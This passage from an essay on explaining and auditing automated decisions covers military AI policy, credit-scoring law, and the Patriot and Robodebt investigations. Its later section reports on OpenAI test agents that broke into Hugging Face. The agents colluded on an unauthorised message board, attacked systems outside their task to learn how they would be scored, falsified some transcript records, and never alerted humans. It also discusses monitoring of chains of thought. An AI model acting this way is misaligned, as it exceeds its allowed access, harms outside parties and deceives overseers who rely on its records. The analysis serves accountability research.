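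In June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary of War, as the defence secretary is now called, 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been public by early December. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for an outside regulator. Under that arrangement, commanders could demand explanations from their subordinates, but nobody outside the chain of command would have the same right.

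The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of the directive's language into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, but someone would still have to decide what "appropriate" means.

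The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the new doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that faster warfare may require fully autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. Outsiders can't easily check either statement while the doctrine is unpublished.

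According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. An auditor could use this record to learn which model helped write a targeting program, but not why the program recommended a particular building as a target.

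NATO and Britain use similarly broad language. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, quotes NATO's principles of responsible use, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". They also include a principle of explainability and traceability. These are policy commitments by the allies and don't have the force of a treaty.

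JSP 936, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and under that policy the relevant people should have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. JSP 936 is an internal ministry rule, so a civilian harmed by a British system couldn't expect to enforce it as they might a statute.

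The repeated use of "appropriate" is reasonable, because missile defence and a two-day search need different kinds of oversight. But an auditor can't test a system against the word alone. Before each use of a system, somebody has to write down what "appropriate" means in that setting, for example how many recommendations an operator may handle in an hour and what she must be able to check.

### The talks at the United Nations

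States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

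Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

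Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee's resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would give test results and explanations direct legal importance, because a state would have to show that it could predict what its weapon would do.

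Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it. Blanchard and Bruun consider adding such software to the existing talks, starting a separate process or taking no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Adding the software to the existing talks would avoid having to set up new ones, but countries there already disagree about autonomous weapons, and any one of them could block agreement on this subject too.

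## How companies automate judgement, and the reasons they owe

States still disagree about how to treat software that recommends a target but leaves the decision to a person. The EU's highest court answered a similar question about consumer credit in 2023, ruling that a company that only supplies a score can be making the decision. People refused credit can also demand reasons, whereas the military rules described so far give no clear right of this kind to people harmed by a weapon. The quality of those reasons depends partly on how the company turned judgement into software. Two common ways are decision tables and scorecards.

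### Decision tables

In a decision table, each row is a rule. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard maintained by an industry body called the Object Management Group, sets out how software should read such tables. A purchasing manager who might once have compared vendors with Compsim's business tool could write her policy like this:

| Row | Delivery score | Order value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
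| 1 | below 60 | – | Reject |
| 2 | – | over €100,000 | Refer to a manager |
| 3 | 60 or more | €100,000 or less | Approve |

A row matches if all its input cells are true. Business Process Incubator's *DMN* explains that a hyphen means the input is irrelevant to that row, so the cell always counts as true. Row 3 approves Bidder B, which has 85 for delivery, for an €80,000 order. Row 1 rejects Bidder A because it has only 50 for delivery. Its excellent price can't make up for this, although it could in the weighted sum of price and delivery.

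If the order is worth €150,000, bidder A matches both row 1 and row 2, and the result depends on the table's hit policy. Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* lists three policies that return a single row's output. Under "unique", only one row may match, so this overlap is an error. Under "any", several rows may match if they all give the same decision, which these don't. Under "first", the software uses the first matching row and rejects the bidder. Moving row 2 to the top would send the same bidder to a manager, even though no rule had changed. Red Hat, a software company, discourages "first" tables in its notes on the standard because their meaning depends on the order of the rows. An auditor therefore needs the whole table and its hit policy, as well as the row that matched.

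Suppose a new bidder has no delivery record. DMN treats a blank as a special value called null. Comparing null with 60 gives neither true nor false, so rows 1 and 3 don't match. Row 2 ignores the delivery score, so a large order still goes to a manager. For an €80,000 order no row matches, and the table returns null. The outcome then depends on code outside the table. If that code stops only the bidders marked "Reject", a company with no record gets the order. If a programmer has already replaced the blank with zero, row 1 rejects the company for poor delivery.

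The manager can avoid this by adding a row that tests for a blank and refers it to a person. A catch-all row at the bottom is more common in "first" tables, but it gives the same answer to a blank and to a case nobody thought of. The list of issues that the standards body OMG keeps for *Decision Model and Notation* includes a complaint that returning null is "not enough for reporting/handling errors", marked as resolved for version 1.6. An investigator who finds only a null in the records may not know whether the data, a row or the formula was at fault.

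Decision tables are easy to check for completeness, because each row covers a definite range and software can search for gaps and overlaps. If a table rejects bidders with a delivery score below 60, the search can't show whether 60 is a sensible limit. It also can't show whether the policy behind a table is lawful, which became the central issue in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. "Rejected because delivery was below 60" is a faithful explanation, but a bidder that scored 59 gets the same explanation as one that scored 20.

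### Ranking the reasons for a credit score

A credit scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Analysts usually set the points from records of how earlier borrowers repaid, so a scorecard resembles policy capturing, except that it is based on real outcomes instead of an expert's ratings.

Suppose an applicant gets 20 of 60 points for time at her address, 45 of 50 for income and 10 of 40 for recent defaults, where more points mean a better record. Her total is 75 out of 150, and the pass mark is 90. She lost 40 points on her address, 30 on defaults and 5 on income, so the lender gives time at address and recent defaults as its main reasons for refusing her.

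Those reasons fully account for her score, because the points she lost add up to 75, the gap between her total and a perfect one. No hidden factor affected the result. But the scorecard contains no explanation of why a short stay at an address should count against her. People who move often may be harder to trace, or they may tend to be younger. The analysts needed to know only that earlier borrowers with short stays had defaulted more often.

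The ranking also depends on measuring her losses from the maximum. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, describes two other baselines in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on credit notices. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. With invented averages, the results are:

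| Baseline | Time at address | Income | Recent defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points | 60 (she is 40 below) | 50 (5 below) | 40 (30 below) |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 (10 below) | 35 (10 above) | 30 (20 below) |
| Average of all applicants | 45 (25 below) | 40 (5 above) | 32 (22 below) |

Her leading reason is defaults when she is compared with people who just passed, but her address when she is compared with all applicants or the maximum. Each ranking is arithmetically correct and describes the same decision. She would probably learn most from the comparison with people who just passed, since she needs only 15 more points. The bureau also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those from one of its two averages, so a lender that measures from the maximum should check that it usually gets the same reasons. An auditor should check that the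 lender didn't switch baselines to keep an awkward reason out of its letters.

### What American lenders must tell people

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. According to the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The rules don't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

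Under American law, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. The law requires the explanation to be faithful to the decision, but not to be very informative.

The rules are more carefully written for decisions that combine software with a person. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passes that stage but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after a further review, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and that review. A navy could apply the same rules to decision-support software, because they would stop operators from blaming the software for their own choices.

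Under the commentary, a lender that can't decide without a missing fact the applicant could have supplied may ask her for it or refuse her because the application is incomplete. If the lender has enough data to decide anyway, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing her, for example to conceal a low score.

These provisions were still in the commentary in August 2026. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) reminded lenders using new kinds of data and technology that their reasons must be specific and accurate. The bureau's web page for the circular now labels the content as archived. This doesn't remove the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation, though lenders may read it as a sign of weaker enforcement.

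### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. People must still have safeguards, which for decisions based on a contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

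SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that these duties didn't apply to its scores. A woman called OQ in the court papers had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

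This left her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't decided anything. In a set of conference slides, Blasek (2025) draws the problem as a loop in which the bank and the agency can each deny the customer an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the ruling rests on this factual finding. If lenders had regularly approved people with low scores, SCHUFA's argument would have been much stronger.

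The same test would be useful for military decision support, although the judgment concerns personal data and has no legal force there. If operators accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the software may in effect be making the decisions, even if it is called advisory. But the operators may also be checking properly and accepting so many because the software is good, so a navy would still need the test with planted mistakes.

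Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited the right to an explanation on 21 October 2026. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell four people the weights of its most important criteria. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that the federal judges overturned those rulings because the Dresden court hadn't established that a score had decisively influenced how anyone treated them. But the judges also made such influence easier to prove, since courts will presume that a score was decisive if a person shows that SCHUFA sent it to a company and that the company refused her soon afterwards.

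The lawsuits concern SCHUFA's old scores, which it plans to retire by the end of 2028, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf*. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), warns against dismissing the judgments as outdated for that reason. The complaint in her title seems fair, because someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can't use this right to find a mistake beforehand. The limit does spare the agencies from explaining scores that affected nobody.

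### What a usable explanation contains

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU had to say what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The agency's explanation was plausible, but the Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that it was contrary to the facts.

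An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after her score, so that CK could check all this.

The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which data the agency used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and it must enable her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

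The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. For the applicant with 75 points, a lender could write: "You needed 90 points. If your last default had been over two years old, you would have got 25 points for defaults instead of 10, and we would have accepted you." This is more useful than giving "recent defaults" as the reason, because she can dispute the date or wait. She can also work out that a pay rise wouldn't have been enough, since it could add at most 5 points.

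The lender can still choose which change to mention in such a letter. Fifteen more points for time at address would have had the same effect. The lender should probably list both, and warn her that the scorecard or the pass mark may change before she applies again.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Because the company's interest in secrecy still counts, CK may never see the formula.

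This divides the work sensibly between explanation and audit. The customer gets a short account she can use, and someone with more time and expertise can compare it with the real model. But the process is slow. CK won a ruling in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to get it enforced when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later.

### A scorecard that people can add up

SCHUFA replaced its main scores on 17 March 2026. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* links the change to transparency concerns that grew after the two EU judgments, and reports that 12 criteria replaced about 250 items of data. SCHUFA calls the new score the "world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". People can add up their own points and get the same total a lender sees.

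MobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points SCHUFA awards, up to a total of 999. A clean payment record earns up to 264 points, no enquiries about current accounts or credit cards in the past year up to 117, and 20 years at the same address up to 94. Someone with 800 points is in the top class, which starts at 776. If she moved house and lost all 94 address points, she would have 706 and drop two classes to "acceptable", even though she had paid every bill on time. She could quickly find the cause, but she still wouldn't know why SCHUFA considers a move so important.

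The scorecard also shows that a readable model can fail to distinguish between different facts. An instalment loan paid off properly earns 19 points, while one that is still open or ended badly earns none. On this criterion, a borrower who is paying on schedule therefore gets the same points as one who failed to pay. SCHUFA is clearer about unresolved payment defaults, for which it gives no score rather than a very low one.

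The transparency may not cover everything lenders use. Ntv's *Bericht* (2026) relayed findings in September that SCHUFA also uses scores consumers can't see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejects the accusation of secrecy. If a lender relies on extra data, adding up the 12 criteria correctly won't explain why it refused credit.

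### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", except those that detect fraud. A high-risk system must automatically log events, and both its provider and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't clearly require them to store every input and weight needed to replay a loan decision. A customer who complains after a year may also find the logs gone, unless banking rules require the lender to keep them longer.

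The oversight rules require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Oversight of this kind is the opposite of an operator pressing "accept" under "DIVERT 0.71".

Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A borrower would therefore ask the bank, while the *SCHUFA* judgment helps her to question the agency. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so borrowers will probably still rely mainly on the GDPR in many credit cases.

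Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates.

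The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The patrol craft's software would be exempt while only the navy used it, but not if a coastguard used it for policing. An introductory passage also excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people. A hand-written decision table could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a neural network doing the same job, even though either could unfairly refuse the same loan.

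### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Companies object that people who know the scoring rules will chase points without becoming more reliable. Under SCHUFA's new score, somebody might avoid asking about a better bank account, or keep an old credit card they never use. But nobody can fake 20 years at an address if the agency checks it, and a lender should welcome people paying their bills on time to gain points. The objection is strongest for factors that are easy to change and only correlate with good repayment. A lender could reasonably give those factors fewer points, because they may stop predicting repayment once people know about them.

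Disclosing the weights is much more dangerous for a patrol craft. A smuggler who learned that a missing identification signal added 25 points to a vessel's score would switch the signal on. This is a good reason to keep a navy's weights from the public, but not from an auditor with security clearance.

The case for secrecy is that competitors could copy a published model. Blasek sets out a version in which weights and comparison groups are trade secrets that take priority over the customer's interest in transparency. The CJEU has rejected that priority as a general rule, and SCHUFA now publishes the points it once refused to disclose. SCHUFA probably risks little by doing so, because it holds data on more than 68 million people and a rival with only the points table couldn't calculate their scores. A small company whose main asset is an unusual model has more to lose and would benefit most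 from showing the model only to a court or regulator.

Cost is a reasonable objection if a person has to write each explanation. An hour of an analyst's time at €60 would cost as much as six months of payments on CK's contract. But with a scorecard, software can subtract the points and fill in a standard letter for almost nothing. Explanations cost more for complex learned models, so the duty to explain gives companies a reason to use simpler ones. Whether this makes lending decisions worse depends on how much accuracy is lost with the simpler models. SCHUFA's move from 250 items to 12 would be a good test if the company published how well the old and new scores predicted defaults among the same people.

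### Do the explanations help anyone?

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether credit notices are accurate, or whether people can use them. The closest is a report by vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, which collects complaints about SCHUFA's new score. One man said he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, yet scored 695. Another person said the sharp drop in a score was neither transparent nor justified.

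People who complain to a consumer group are not a fair sample, so the report can't show how often the score is wrong. It does show that some people are dissatisfied even when they can add up the points. None of the 12 criteria measures savings, which would explain how the man with €300,000 could get 695. Breaking down his points would not address his objection that a measure of creditworthiness should take his money into account.

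A regulator could test the accuracy of lenders' reasons by sampling 500 refusal letters at random, recalculating each score from the stored data and counting the letters whose main reasons didn't match the recalculation. To test usefulness, it could have lenders send some refused applicants the usual list of reasons and others a statement of what would have changed the result. It would then ask both groups what they needed to do to qualify, and check a year later how many had got credit and were keeping up their payments.

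## When automated decisions were investigated

A regulator that samples refusal letters can find bad decisions before anyone complains, but more often outsiders look closely at automated decisions only after serious harm. Investigators examined the American Patriot missile system, Australia's Robodebt scheme and a group of OpenAI's agents after such harm. In all three cases somebody could trace at least part of what had happened, but being able to trace it did little to prevent the harm.

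### The Patriot missile system, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both men aboard the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer compared an object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria, including whether it answered an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The Tornado didn't answer, and its descent fitted the other criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The investigators thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from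 Iraq. Broad criteria catch more missiles but also more friendly aircraft, so somebody had in effect made a soft decision about that trade-off before the battery reached Kuwait.

Under Patriot's criteria, a missing reply was evidence of an enemy. This is usually sensible because a missile won't reply, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment won't either. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but had never loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

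The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew followed its rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment. The British inquiry listed that equipment as one of eight contributory factors. Although the investigators shared their evidence, their findings could give the public quite different impressions of what had gone wrong.

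The British investigators used the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses to establish that the flight path met the criteria and that the battery had been sending its encrypted signal correctly. They couldn't prove why the Tornado didn't reply, or how long it had been failing to reply. A missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, but the investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered a signal at any point in its mission. An empty fault log may mean that the equipment passed or that nobody tested it. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended getting a positive reply from every aircraft after take-off, which would remove this doubt.

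On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the official summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. The operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch.

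The two batteries' reports may not have been independent, like the news reports in Heckerman's Chernobyl example, because both batteries could have misread the same flight path. The second battery had its own radar, so its report added some evidence, though probably less than the operators thought. The summary took more than 20 months to appear and didn't explain how anyone had mistaken a plane for a faster missile.

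The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put these errors in context. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, that would still be about four friendly aircraft.

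The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also admitted that investigators often had "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The full report is secret, so only a summary is public.

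Giving operators more control will help only if they know when to doubt the system. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats and not false alarms. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* concludes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. These crews had little time, information or training to check the system, so the accidents don't show that human checks are useless.

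Tracing the classification exposed the problem with the criteria, but only after two men had died. The Army might have found the problem earlier by testing the criteria on the flight paths of aircraft returning to base, with the friend-or-foe reply switched off. A missing reply was quite foreseeable. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

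### Robodebt, 2015–2019

Robodebt's central rule was much simpler than Patriot's criteria. Australians on certain benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. To look for overpayments, the government compared those reports with employers' figures from the tax office. The figures often covered a whole year, so the software divided the year's pay evenly among 26 fortnights.

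Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. While she is out of work, she truthfully reports an income of zero and receives a benefit. The software spreads her pay evenly over the year, counting A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so all 13 reports look false.

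An invented benefit rule shows how this becomes a debt. Say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The woman is entitled to the full A$500 when she has no income, but an income of A$1,000 would reduce her entitlement to 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50. The software therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and that she owes A$5,850, when in fact she owes nothing.

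The software needed her income for each fortnight but didn't have it. Her payslips or her employer's records would have shown it. Government staff had previously done more of this checking, but Robodebt left it largely to recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find them, Robodebt could still use the average. As with the Tornado, the system treated the lack of a reply as evidence against the person.

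Robodebt's rule was wrong even though it was explicit and easy to trace. Anyone with the yearly income figure could repeat the calculation and reproduce each wrongful debt exactly. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The law required the government to work out benefits from actual fortnightly income, and an average couldn't prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight.

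The most revealing records came from the offices where people had approved the scheme. In 2014, before it began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned that debts calculated from averages might be unlawful. The Royal Commission used emails, briefings and testimony to trace what officials did with this advice, but relied on people's memories for conversations that nobody had written down. It also heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides, but couldn't establish how many there had been.

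Others spotted the fault long before the Royal Commission. In 2017 members of a tribunal began cancelling debts because an average didn't prove them. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the rulings weren't published, so people with the same kind of debt didn't hear of them. The national ombudsman investigated that year without finding the scheme unlawful, and the Royal Commission later concluded that officials had misled his office. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

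The error was easy to demonstrate because the rule was explicit. If a neural network had produced the debts, the tribunal might have needed experts to show what was wrong. But even with an explicit rule, people still had to compare it with the law, and officials had to act on what they found. A trial on a few hundred people whose payslips the government already held would have shown the problem at very little cost.

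### OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that the agents were operating under reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

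Investigators had far more evidence about the agents' reasons than the Patriot inquiries had about the crews' reasons. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts recording each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

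These records changed the explanation for the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. Many had impossible tasks, and their chains of thought show that they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Without the chains of thought, it would have been hard to explain why agents that already had the answers went on to attack another company.

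This finding is less certain than it may sound. The researchers had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or earlier records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The July account therefore seems more incomplete than wrong.

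The evidence of coordination is stronger, because it doesn't depend only on what the agents wrote about themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, to send information to the rest. An agent whose run was about to end couldn't benefit from the result, so these experiments are good evidence that the agents were pursuing a shared aim. It is less clear why they cooperated so readily. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that they had been trained to work together in some situations, but the investigation didn't cover training.

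In many chains of thought, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An investigator would rarely get such a direct statement from a person. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### How far investigators could trust the agents' records

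The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record of a command or its output was partly false. Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious tests and saw no sign of a larger deception, but they couldn't rule one out, since successful tampering might leave no trace. According to their chains of thought, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and had very little interest in hiding from people. But an auditor who relies on a record should know whether the system under investigation could have altered it.

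There was also too much evidence for the researchers to read it all themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model.

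GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as harmless. The researchers found no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. They spot-checked what they could, and believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Their broad findings on coordination are more reliable than any single anecdote or percentage because they rest on many messages and actions that agree.

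OpenAI also decided what the researchers could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their report gives a formal start date of 26 June, but nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

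According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a fuller inquiry would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation could explain much about why agents joined the attack once they had found the message board, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do so.

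### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI learned without a long investigation that its agents were communicating. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, says that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and didn't tell senior staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using such a board to move through the network but decided that the test didn't need to stop.

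An outage on 4 July led to another security investigation, and OpenAI paused some tests. On 6 July it replaced the system the agents had been using, which erased the messages on the old board. It approved a restart the next day, and by 8 July agents were communicating again. The replacement destroyed evidence about the agents' earlier behaviour, though it may have been a sensible security measure. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

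In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) claims that the safeguards it uses for public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It plans to monitor agents' chains of thought more closely and to strengthen its response to incidents. The stronger response may matter more, because on 27 June staff had an alarm and knew about the message board but let the test continue.

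## What a decision record must contain, and who can check it

OpenAI's investigators had only the records the company had kept, and the agents had falsified some of them. An organisation that plans ahead can choose what its software records, how long the data are kept and who may read them. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and several researchers think robots and military systems should carry something similar.

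### Flight recorders for robots

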